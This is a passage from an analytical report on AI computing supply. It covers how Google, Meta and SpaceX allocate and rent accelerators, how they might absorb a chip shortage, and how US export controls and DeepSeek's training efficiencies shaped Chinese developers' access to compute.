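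It is less clear that the shortage held back Gemini itself. Gemini 3.5 Pro missed three release dates in 2026, and in August Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, stepped down as its chief executive. Nolan (2026) reported in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that three DeepMind engineers told Fortune the delays came from neglecting Gemini's programming ability. But Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026), in the SemiAnalysis article *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, blamed poor allocation of computing capacity as well as the loss of key researchers, and gave DeepMind no chance of producing a leading model again.

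That forecast proved wrong within three months. Google had released Gemini 4 Argon by October, when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked a Gemini 4 model first. Google evidently had enough chips for its main model, even though other DeepMind projects went without.

### Renting from SpaceX

Google has also had to rent chips from another company. It agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs from October 2026 to June 2029, according to Techzine's *Google to pay SpaceX $920M every month for xAI compute*. In a statement quoted by The Next Web, Google called this "bridge capacity" and said demand for Gemini Enterprise, its platform for AI agents, had exceeded its expectations.

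Google needed the chips badly enough to pay about $11.50 per GPU per hour. Even if every GPU were a GB200, Google would be paying about $4.50 per H100e per hour, while Epoch AI's figures suggest that its own TPUs cost it less than $1. On Alphabet's July earnings call, managers acknowledged that such capacity is expensive in the short term but expected serving large customers to pay off later, according to a summary in StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

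The rented GPUs would add about 280,000 H100e if they were all GB200s, equal to 8% of what Google had running at the end of 2025. Google can't depend on them as a reserve, because either company can cancel on 90 days' notice, as Wccftech reported. Anthropic faces the same risk in renting from SpaceX.

### Could Google take chips back from its customers?

Google can't recover TPUs it has sold. Kan and colleagues estimate that more than 20% of all TPUs shipped between mid-2026 and the end of 2027 will go directly to Anthropic, in addition to the many that Anthropic and Meta rent. They criticise Google for selling so much to its rivals on long contracts with no way to return the capacity to DeepMind. Pichai defended the sales on Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) by saying that larger volumes lower Google's costs and help it invest in the next generation of chips. That may help DeepMind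 in the long run, but it won't give the lab more chips during a shortage in 2027.

Google has more control over the chips that customers rent in its own data centres. It could reassign them within days, but that would break contracts that account for much of its expected growth. Google Cloud's backlog, the value of signed contracts it has yet to fulfil, rose from $240 billion at the end of 2025 to $567.7 billion in September 2026, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). In April, when the backlog stood at $462 billion, Alphabet expected to earn just over half of it within two years. A cloud company that took back chips in the first serious shortage would also find it harder to sign long contracts afterwards.

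Alphabet would hurt its own investments too. It owns part of Anthropic, and in the first quarter of 2026 it reported $37.7 billion of other income, mainly from the rising value of its stakes in private companies, compared with $39.7 billion from its operations. Alphabet has also given $98.5 billion of guarantees and similar support for other companies' data centres and power equipment. If Google cut off a customer that then couldn't pay for a guaranteed data centre, Google might have to pay instead.

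DeepMind does have priority for capacity that Google has not yet promised to anyone. Pichai said in October that Google had moved some capacity from Cloud to research on its most advanced models, which he called a non-negotiable priority, according to 每经网's *谷歌CEO：公司正牺牲云业务短期收入支持前沿AI研发，2027年算力难以锁定* (2026). He accepted that Cloud would lose some sales in the short term, and said customers would find it extremely difficult to reserve capacity for 2027. EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026) describes the policy as giving DeepMind "first claim" on capacity.

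Kan and colleagues had concluded in August that Cloud had won the internal contest. They estimated that Gemini was bringing in $12 billion a year, far less than they expected Google to earn from renting out AI capacity and selling TPUs by the end of 2027. Pichai's statement is better evidence of how Google now divides its spare chips, though he has an obvious interest in reassuring people about Gemini. Cloud has hardly suffered so far. Haranas (2026) reported in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* that its revenue rose 103% in the third quarter, and its backlog grew by more than $50 billion. But each new contract reduces the capacity Google will be free to move later.

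A severe shortage would test the policy much harder. Suppose TPU deliveries halved in a year like 2025, leaving Google 28% below plan, and Google protected DeepMind completely. If DeepMind was due to have 46% of the fleet, the rest of Google would have less than half of its planned capacity. That would still be about 75% more than it had at the start of the year, so Google could probably keep existing services going. Google would have trouble delivering the growth it had already sold to Cloud customers, and would probably have to rent more chips at high prices or give DeepMind less than planned. Gemini's main training runs would be the last to lose chips. Research projects with no direct use for Gemini would probably stop early, as some did in 2024.

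## Meta and SpaceXAI: companies that own Nvidia-based fleets

Like Google, Meta and SpaceX own most of the chips their AI labs use, but they buy them mainly from Nvidia. A delay to a new Nvidia generation would set both labs back. In that case, Meta could move chips to its lab from the systems that choose posts and advertisements. SpaceX could take back chips it has rented to other developers, but it would have to give months of notice and would lose a lot of revenue.

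### Meta's fleet

By the end of 2025, Meta had bought about 2.3 million H100e of accelerators, roughly a tenth of the world's AI computing capacity. Nvidia chips made up 1.84 million of this and AMD's Instinct chips 0.46 million. Epoch AI estimates that three quarters of the fleet was running, and that about half of the running chips, or 892,000 H100e, served Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division. Including rented chips, the lab had about 996,000 H100e, four times as much as a year earlier.

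About a quarter of the computing capacity Meta had bought, almost 600,000 H100e, was not yet running at the end of 2025. If a factory stoppage had ended all deliveries then, Meta could still have increased its working fleet by about a third by installing those chips.

After that, its growth would depend mostly on Nvidia. Epoch AI's figures imply that Nvidia supplied 84% of the capacity Meta bought in 2025, when its fleet grew 2.8-fold. If Nvidia's deliveries halved in another year like that, Meta would end the year 27% below plan. AMD supplied the other 16%. That share is less certain because Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership relies on analysts' 2024 estimates of who was buying AMD's chips.

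Meta also designs its own accelerator, MTIA (Meta Training and Inference Accelerator), mainly to run its recommendation models. Meta had so few MTIA chips in 2025 that Epoch AI leaves them out of Meta's fleet. More of them could help Meta's AI lab even if they never ran a chatbot, because each recommendation job moved to MTIA would free Nvidia or AMD chips. They would not help if TSMC's plants in Taiwan stopped.

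### Advertising as a competitor and a reserve

Meta's recommendation systems decide which posts and advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram. Meta trains their large models on thousands of GPUs. The systems support an advertising business worth more than $200 billion a year, so Meta has a strong reason to allocate new chips to them. In early 2025, Meta expected most of that year's capital spending to go to its core business rather than generative AI, and SemiAnalysis believes that larger recommendation models still bring good returns.

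The same systems are also a reserve for the AI lab, because Meta can reassign their GPUs without outside permission. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) lists five American companies that together own over 70% of the world's AI computing capacity, and Meta is the only one that isn't a major cloud company. It doesn't have many outside customers with contracts for its chips, although it may start renting some out.

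How much a shortage would hurt the lab therefore depends on a decision inside Meta. Suppose Nvidia's deliveries halved in a year like 2025:

| How Meta divides the loss | AI lab, below plan | Recommendations and other uses, below plan |
|---|---|---|
| Protects the lab completely | 0% | 56% |
| Cuts both equally | 27% | 27% |
| Protects recommendations completely | 52% | 0% |

In the first case, the recommendation systems would still end the year with slightly more capacity than they started with. Meta would be giving up growth in those systems, but could probably keep existing services running. This calculation assumes the lab was due to have 52% of the fleet. Epoch AI's range for that share is 33–81%, so the reserve could be much larger or smaller.

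Using the reserve would cost Meta advertising revenue. Renting 100,000 H100e for a year at the prices Epoch AI assumes for Meta's 2025 contracts would cost about $1.2 billion, or 0.6% of $200 billion in advertising revenue. Meta would do better to rent if taking the same capacity away from recommendations reduced that revenue by more than 0.6%. At the roughly $4.50 per H100e per hour that Google agreed to pay SpaceX in 2026, the threshold rises to about 2%. Redirecting chips therefore makes most sense when rents are very high or there is nothing to rent. Meta would probably start with the chips that train recommendation models, since delaying a new model does less immediate damage than failing to show advertisements.

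Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has promised the AI lab "by far the greatest compute per researcher", which suggests he would protect its computing supply. But Meta has less room to sacrifice advertising than it had a year ago. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly double that of a year earlier. Over the same period, Meta's operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, fell from 40% to 20% (Meta, 2026). Both legal settlements and AI spending reduced its profit.

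### Meta's cloud contracts

Meta (2025) told investors in October of that year that its computing needs had outgrown its expectations, and that it would both build its own data centres and contract with cloud companies. Epoch AI lists four contracts from 2025:

| Supplier | Reported value | Duration | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $20 billion (unconfirmed) | unknown | $3.3 billion if six years |
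| CoreWeave | $14.2 billion | to the end of 2031 | $2.3 billion |
| Google | $10 billion | six years | $1.6 billion |
| Nebius | $3 billion | five years | $0.6 billion |

These four contracts total about $7.8 billion a year, which would rent roughly 660,000 H100e at 2025 prices, or two thirds of the AI lab's capacity at the end of that year. The list may be incomplete. Meta disclosed $40 billion of cloud contracts signed in October 2025 alone, which may overlap with these four, and signed another deal with CoreWeave in April 2026.

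Very little of this capacity was running when Meta signed for it. Epoch AI's median estimate for the end of 2025 is 91,000 rented H100e, with a one in four chance that there were none. CoreWeave's accounts support a low estimate, since no customer apart from its top two, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, brought in more than 10% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026. Meta was therefore paying CoreWeave at most about $800 million a year, around a third of the contract's full rate.

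These contracts diversify Meta's cloud providers more than its chips. CoreWeave and Nebius specialise in renting out Nvidia GPUs, so a fault in Nvidia's next chip would delay them as well as Meta's own orders. Google would be the most useful of the four if that happened because Meta can rent TPUs from it, though the public figures don't show how much of the $10 billion is for TPUs. But Google also has to supply its own lab and has little capacity left to sell for 2027.

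### SpaceXAI and the Colossus sites

SpaceXAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026. It had about 615,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Two sites near Memphis held 554,000 of those, and Epoch AI estimates that the company rented most of the rest, probably including 20,000 H100s from Oracle.

SpaceXAI's first site, Colossus 1, had 100,000 Nvidia Hopper GPUs running in September 2024 and 200,000 by February 2025. It later added 30,000 Blackwells. Colossus 2 had opened with 110,000 GB200s by October 2025 and added another 110,000 Blackwells by April 2026. *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that SpaceX told investors it had brought one cluster there online in 91 days. CoreWeave needed about that long in early 2025 just to install hardware that had already arrived.

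SpaceX builds quickly partly because it prepares power and cooling before it has the chips. Musk explained on an August earnings call that GPUs cost far more than the equipment around them, so idle buildings are cheaper than idle chips. SpaceX can therefore use a shipment soon after it arrives, but any delay in the chips directly delays new capacity. A company still waiting for electricity could not have used the chips on time anyway.

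Musk also told investors that SpaceX had "decided to build exclusively on Nvidia" (Bavto, 2026). The company expected to have more than 2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2026, and Musk forecast that it would be closer to 10 than to 5 a year later. If the plan is 7.5 gigawatts and Nvidia's deliveries halved for the year, SpaceX would finish with 4.75, or 37% below plan. OpenAI would fall about 22% short in the same case, because it plans to grow less and to get some of its chips from other designers. Musk's target may be unrealistic even without a shock, but with a target of 5 gigawatts, SpaceX's shortfall would still be 30%.

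In June 2026, SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) disclosed that the company had no long-term contracts with its chip suppliers and bought all its GPUs through individual purchase orders. SpaceX warned that suppliers "may prioritize capacity for such other customers", including its competitors. Two months later, Musk said he had an understanding with Nvidia that SpaceX would receive "a very significant percentage" of its GPUs in 2027. This is believable because SpaceX put $15.8 billion into AI infrastructure in the second quarter. But unless SpaceX has since signed a contract, it may have little legal protection if Nvidia sells the chips to other customers.

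SpaceX also plans a chip factory called Terafab, possibly with Tesla and Intel, but neither company has to stay in the project. The factory would come too late to help in a 2027 shortage.

### SpaceX as a landlord

SpaceX began renting out its chips in May 2026 because it had more than it could use. Fortune (2026) attributed the Anthropic deal to SpaceX's chatbot, Grok, not using all of its data-centre capacity, while Anthropic had more users than its chips could serve. SpaceX signed with Google in June. Wccftech reported that SpaceX also agreed to rent GB300s in Colossus 2 to the start-up Reflection AI for $150 million a month.

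Two later changes have probably left SpaceXAI with a small part of the fleet. Google's rental started at the full rate in October, and Anthropic expanded its contract. Epoch AI forecasts that the two Colossus sites will have about 2.1 million H100e by early 2027. Judging by the monthly fees, Anthropic may have 1 to 1.2 million of that, Google about 280,000 and Reflection perhaps 45,000. That would leave SpaceXAI with 550,000 to 800,000, compared with 1.1 million in mid-2026 and about 615,000 at the end of 2025. These are rough estimates because rents have changed and SpaceX has not published the split.

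The chips that SpaceXAI rents out are also its reserve. They already have power and cooling, and SpaceXAI's software runs on Nvidia GPUs, so it could use them soon after the customers left. SpaceX planned for this, and Musk said he had told Anthropic "we might need it back at some point" if computing became very scarce, according to The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic*.

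However, SpaceX would need months to take the chips back. Google's contract lets either side give 90 days' notice after 31 December 2026, so Google could keep its 110,000 GPUs until about the end of March 2027. SpaceX can't end its two agreements with Anthropic before early April and the end of May. It could recover the chips in its small contract with Reflection sooner, since Asianet Newsable reports that the 90-day exit opened after three months. If Nvidia's deliveries stopped in December 2026, SpaceXAI would have to get through most of the winter with the chips it was already using, so the rented-out chips would be much more useful in a long shortage than in a sudden one.

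Suppose SpaceX kept renting out about 1.4 gigawatts throughout 2027 and gave all its new capacity to SpaceXAI. The lab would be due 6.1 of the planned 7.5 gigawatts. If Nvidia's deliveries halved and every customer stayed, the lab would get 3.35 gigawatts, 45% less than planned. Taking back every rented chip would reduce the shortfall to 22%.

Getting those chips would cost SpaceX a lot of revenue. Its AI business brought in $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than its Starlink satellite internet service (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). Anthropic apparently paid about two thirds of that AI revenue. Google's contract is worth another $11 billion a year.

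These rents are very high compared with the cost of the equipment. SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, told investors that its AI spending pays for itself in less than a year. Bavto objects that Johnsen never specified which costs he was counting, but a rough check supports Johnsen's claim. SpaceX spent about $26 billion on AI infrastructure from 2024 to March 2026 and built about a gigawatt of capacity. At that rate, the 110,000 GPUs Google rents and the buildings around them cost about $6 billion, roughly half of what Google pays in a year. As long as SpaceX could buy new chips at near-normal prices, it would do better to buy them than to take back the ones Google rents. It would have a reason to take chips back only if it could not get new ones, or if Musk thought the next Grok model was worth more than the rent.

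A shortage would make that choice harder because other developers would offer even more for the same chips. SpaceX could also take back only part of the capacity.

### Owning and renting during a shock

Owning chips protects a developer best against losing capacity it already has. No cloud company can cancel Meta's access to its own data centres, and Meta can switch a GPU from advertisements to research at any time. A developer that rents chips can also reassign them, but only until the contract ends. Anthropic could lose its SpaceX capacity in spring 2027, while Meta's CoreWeave contract runs to 2031, so the length of a contract can matter as much as who owns the chips.

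Installed chips also become more valuable when new ones are late. Epoch AI cites three-year rental prices of $1.30–1.60 per H100e per hour in August 2025, about a third of what Google agreed to pay SpaceX ten months later. The contracts are not fully comparable, since Google's can end much sooner. Still, renting chips cost far more in 2026, which hurt developers that needed extra capacity and meant owners could earn more from spare chips. Developers with long fixed-price rentals avoided the increase on the chips they were already renting.

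Chip price increases affect owners sooner than renters. Meta pays more for new chips as soon as Nvidia or a memory maker raises its prices. If a developer has a signed rental contract, the cloud company may absorb the increase, though the developer will probably pay more under its next contract.

Ownership is riskier when chips become plentiful or a much better generation arrives. A data centre with limited power earns less from old chips than it would from new ones, but the owner has already paid for the old ones. In remarks quoted in Briefly's *5 of the biggest takeaways from Meta's Q3 earnings call*, Zuckerberg described Meta's worst case as having "pre-built for a couple of years". Meta would then carry the cost until its needs caught up. SpaceX runs a greater risk, since its customers could leave on 90 days' notice just as the chips lost value. Renting gives limited protection, because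 a developer with a five-year contract usually has to keep paying for old chips too. A supply shock postpones the problem for everyone. If Rubin were late, for example, the 200,000 Hoppers in Colossus 1 would stay useful for longer.

Owning chips does less to secure new ones. Meta orders directly from Nvidia, and Epoch AI estimates that it accounted for about 13% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, compared with 21% for Microsoft and 7–8% for Oracle. Microsoft and Oracle, which both rent chips to OpenAI, were together a larger customer than Meta, so Nvidia would have at least as much reason to prioritise their orders in a shortage. Meta's advantage is that it can use every chip Nvidia delivers to it, whereas Microsoft and Oracle also have customers other than OpenAI.

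## Chinese developers: what happened when supply was restricted

Chinese AI developers have been through a large supply shock. Since October 2022, the United States has barred them from buying the best accelerators, and it later extended the ban to chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the original rules. The developers kept releasing strong models by stockpiling chips, renting others abroad, finding ways to use less computation and buying from Huawei. In November 2026, the US government moved against the rentals too.

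### Four years of export controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. It restricted chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips, which ruled out sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 in China. Nvidia then slowed the links and sold the modified chips there as the A800 and H800. These did arithmetic about as fast as the originals, so buyers lost little except on jobs spread over many chips. In October 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) ended those sales by restricting chips based on their arithmetic speed, regardless of link speed.

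Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had only about 15% of the H200's arithmetic but very fast memory. The Trump administration halted its sale in April 2025 and, according to Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, reversed that decision three months later. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate from April 2026, shows how many Nvidia chips Chinese companies bought legally while each was on sale:

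| Chip | On sale in China | Estimated purchases | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

H100e measures only arithmetic speed, so the table understates how useful the H20 is for inference. An H20 reads its memory at about 4 terabytes a second, compared with 3.35 for an H100. In memory bandwidth, 1.5 million H20s equal nearly 1.8 million H100s, and ChinaTalk describes the H20 as arguably better than the H100 for inference. Until April 2025, the controls therefore restricted training models much more than serving them to users.

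China's government had begun to discourage purchases by the time H20 sales could resume. In the summer of 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected security flaws in the H20. In September, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) also replaced near-automatic refusal with case-by-case review for the much stronger H200. An exporter had to show that its sales to China would not delay American orders or take foundry capacity from American customers. Shipments to China could not exceed half of those to American users, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips first.

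Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). China was refusing most deliveries to build demand for its own chips, according to *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026). In August, it began granting import licences case by case to ByteDance and Tencent. Each company had American permission for up to about 100,000 chips, but most of those had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

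Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H100- and H200-generation chips to China in its third quarter. In mid-November it told investors that it was no longer shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At an assumed $25,000–30,000 per chip, the quarter's sales would be 80,000–96,000 H200s. An H200 counts as one H100e, so one quarter supplied about as much arithmetic capacity as 600,000 H20s.

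### The rules in force in December 2026

Chinese companies could legally rent Nvidia's best chips in Malaysia or even in the United States until 19 November 2026, when a new BIS rule restricted such rentals. Many of these companies had reserved capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

Under the US interim final rule on remote access to GPUs, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China, according to Morrison Foerster's legal guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Linked data centres count as one. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform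 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it about 15,800 units. The threshold therefore equals roughly 760 H100s or 300 GB200s, well below the size of a single large training cluster.

BIS can't switch off chips that are already abroad, so its main leverage over existing data centres is the threat to restrict future deliveries. Operators that already serve large Chinese customers must get a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Operators have a strong reason to comply if they want Vera Rubin chips next year, but less to lose if they don't plan to expand. Morrison Foerster also considers some of the government's assertions about earlier deployments contestable.

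Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*), which should help ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. But ByteDance would presumably need a licence to move its overseas chips from recommendations to its AI lab, whereas Meta can move its chips freely.

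The effects began before the 90 days were up. On 1 December, Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* reported that Nvidia had told partners in Southeast Asia it was temporarily suspending shipments. The rule could still change, since BIS is taking public comments until 19 January and the trade truce between the US and China ends on 10 January.

### Where China's computing capacity comes from

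ChinaTalk estimated China's total by adding up the chips from each source:

| Source | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

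A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on the computing power that Chinese models seem to need, also came to about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but both estimates rest on guesses about smuggling and rentals that nobody can check.

The five large American developers together used about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. China's 2.8 million has to serve all of its developers as well as its banks, universities and online shops.

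Foreign rentals make up 36% of ChinaTalk's total. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, puts them at 23% for 2026 (Garcia Herrero, 2026, *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*). If Chinese companies lost all their foreign rentals at once, they would be 23–36% short. The actual loss should be smaller, because some data centres will get licences and others will stay under the threshold or serve recommendation systems. The think tank had expected the rental share to reach 32% in 2027, so Chinese developers were planning to rely more on the supply that the new rule restricts.

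The delay in sending data over long distances seems unlikely to stop Chinese developers from using rented chips for large training runs, though ChinaTalk cites it as a reason for doubt. The chips in a run mostly exchange data with each other inside one data centre, and an engineer in Beijing can start a run in Malaysia. Moving restricted data out of China is probably a bigger obstacle. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asia.

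### What each developer uses

Chinese developers publish less about their chips than OpenAI or Anthropic. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found no usable information about training hardware in the public documents of over 40% of the roughly 4,000 widely downloaded models it covered. The table separates what developers have disclosed from what others have estimated or reported.

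| Developer | Disclosed | Estimated or reported |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 10,000 A100s in an early cluster; 2,048 H800s for V3 | about 50,000 Nvidia chips in early 2025; Huawei Ascend for V4 |
| Alibaba | its own T-Head chips | training on Nvidia and T-Head chips; rentals in Southeast Asia |
| ByteDance | very little | large rentals in Southeast Asia; Huawei, Cambricon and its own chips |
| Moonshot | H800s for its Kimi K2 model | computing capacity abroad |
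| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Huawei Ascend for training | affected by the limits on overseas computing |

DeepSeek had the most useful stockpile for its size. Its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had collected A100s before the first ban, which stopped further purchases but didn't take away the chips it already had. In January 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, more than half of them H20s.

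ByteDance probably has the most to lose from the November rule. *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상* (황, 2026) reports that DayOne, a Singapore data-centre company, received 69% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from one customer, which Reuters believes is ByteDance. Garcia Herrero's figures imply that ByteDance also borrowed almost $30 billion, reportedly for data centres in Southeast Asia.

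Alibaba can fall back on its own chips, but there are not enough of them. ChinaTalk estimates that its T-Head unit has sold about 470,000. At 0.15 H100e each, they equal about 70,500 H100s. Alibaba also appears to rely on foreign capacity that it doesn't publicize. The New York Times has alleged that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in the Malaysian state of Johor (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*).

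Moonshot and Zhipu are start-ups with neither a chip unit nor a large online business to draw on. Moonshot was short of capacity even before the November rule and paused new subscriptions as it approached the limit of its servers, according to Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*. Ríos and colleagues found only one notable developer, Zhipu, whose own training documents mention Ascend chips.

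Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems, which Nvidia has never been allowed to sell in China. Public evidence neither confirms nor rules this out for any one developer. Even if the allegation is true, the training may have been legal, since it could have taken place in a rented data centre abroad before the rules changed.

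### How DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is the best-documented case of a strong model trained on restricted hardware. DeepSeek's technical report gives 2.788 million H800 chip-hours for the training run on a cluster of 2,048 chips, which works out to about 57 days. A year later, Meta's AI lab had almost 500 times that cluster's capacity.

DeepSeek kept the run small mainly by using mixture-of-experts layers. An ordinary model uses every parameter to process every token (a word or part of one). In V3, most layers contain 256 small networks called experts, and the model sends each token to the eight that suit it best, plus a shared expert that processes every token. As a result, V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

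A common rule of thumb says that training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it needed:

**6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations**

If all 671 billion parameters had been active, the run would have needed 18 times as much computation and occupied the same cluster for more than two and a half years. The real saving is smaller, because a model that uses all its parameters could match V3 with far fewer than 671 billion. As a check on DeepSeek's figures, the formula implies that each chip did about 340 trillion useful operations a second, or 17% of its 8-bit peak, which is a plausible rate for a run like this.

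V3 also compresses its attention memory. To produce each token, a model reads stored data about every earlier token. With standard attention, a model of V3's shape would store 32,768 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers. V3 stores a compressed version with 576 numbers and reconstructs what it needs. At two bytes per number, a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes about 7 gigabytes instead of 400. Many other models already used a simpler method that would need about 25 gigabytes, roughly 3.5 times as much as V3's. The compression mostly saves memory during inference, when it lets one chip serve more users.

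The third saving came from 8-bit arithmetic. Most developers then trained with 16-bit numbers. Storing a number in eight bits halves the memory it needs, and an H800 can multiply 8-bit numbers twice as fast. But rounding errors can build up and spoil the training. To limit these errors, DeepSeek gave each small block of numbers its own scale, added up the results at higher precision and kept the most sensitive parts of the model in 16 or 32 bits. In tests on smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit run's.

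Some of the engineering was a direct response to the export controls. Experts are on different chips, so tokens have to travel between them over links that Nvidia had slowed in the H800. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers and reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for managing communication.

DeepSeek priced V3's training run at $5.576 million by assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour. Many news reports treated this as the cost of developing V3, although DeepSeek wrote that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. DeepSeek must have run a lot of experiments to find so many savings. The figure also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying the cluster. At an assumed $30,000 each, the 2,048 chips alone would have cost about $61 million.

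### DeepSeek-V4 and the move to Huawei

DeepSeek trained V3 only on Nvidia chips. It reportedly used a mix of Nvidia and Huawei chips for V4, released in 2026, but has not disclosed this in its technical documents. Ríos and colleagues describe V4 as close to the frontier among openly available models, and report that DeepSeek serves it on Huawei's Ascend 950 at prices well below those of comparable American models. These prices are weak evidence that Ascend is cheap to run, because DeepSeek or its suppliers may be subsidising the service.

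Developers can move inference to Huawei's Ascend chips more easily than training. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train an earlier model on Ascend, ran into technical problems and went back to Nvidia for training. Running inference on Ascend still frees Nvidia chips for research, as Jalapeño could for OpenAI.

Huawei struggles to make enough chips. Its Ascend 910C joins two processor dies in one package and counts for about 0.77 H100e. Garcia Herrero puts the newer Ascend 950DT and the Siyuan 590, from the Chinese designer Cambricon, 55–75% below the H100. SMIC, China's leading foundry, can't buy ASML's most advanced machines, so it uses older ones to print fine patterns in several passes, which takes longer and spoils more chips. Peddie's *Begging for chips* places SMIC's best process two to three generations behind TSMC's and reports a large backlog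 of orders.

Many of the existing Ascends may contain dies made by TSMC rather than SMIC. ChinaTalk counts 600,000 single-die 910Bs and 650,000 two-die 910Cs, which together contain 1.9 million dies. The think tank CSIS reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend dies, which Huawei obtained through other companies despite the controls. In principle, those dies could account for every Ascend in ChinaTalk's count. Once Huawei has used them up, its Ascend output depends on SMIC.

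Memory limits accelerator production even more tightly. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies had stockpiled HBM beforehand, mostly from Samsung, but each 910C uses eight stacks. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that CXMT, China's main hope for domestic HBM, would make about 2 million stacks in 2026.

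| Basis of the 2026 estimate | Ascend 910Cs | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic HBM alone | 250,000 | 190,000 |
| Huawei's reported plan for the 910C | 600,000 | 460,000 |
| Huawei's reported plan for all Ascend dies (1.6 million) | equal to 800,000 | 610,000 |

Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs. That would take 4.8 million stacks of HBM, more than twice CXMT's expected output, so the rest would have to come from stockpiles or smuggling. Even the highest figure in the table is about a third of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. CXMT should make much more HBM in 2027 and 2028, but the extra supply won't replace foreign rentals in early 2027.

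The November rule worsens the shortage by limiting Chinese designers' access to foreign foundries. TSMC has suspended some of their advanced orders and is steering the designers towards processes more than a decade old, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). ByteDance plans to spend more on its own chips, but Peddie lists it as a customer of Samsung's foundry, which the rule also covers. Designers that turn to SMIC will compete with Huawei and makers of phone and car chips for its production lines.

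Chinese companies are trying to switch to domestic chips. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (more than $4 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027, and is considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to domestic suppliers. Alibaba and ByteDance are also redirecting money. But AsiaOne's sources expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow, and Tencent's spending to fall. These companies have the money but can't find enough chips to buy, so r, the part of a loss that a developer can replace in the exposure formula, is well below 1.

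### Did the controls slow Chinese developers?

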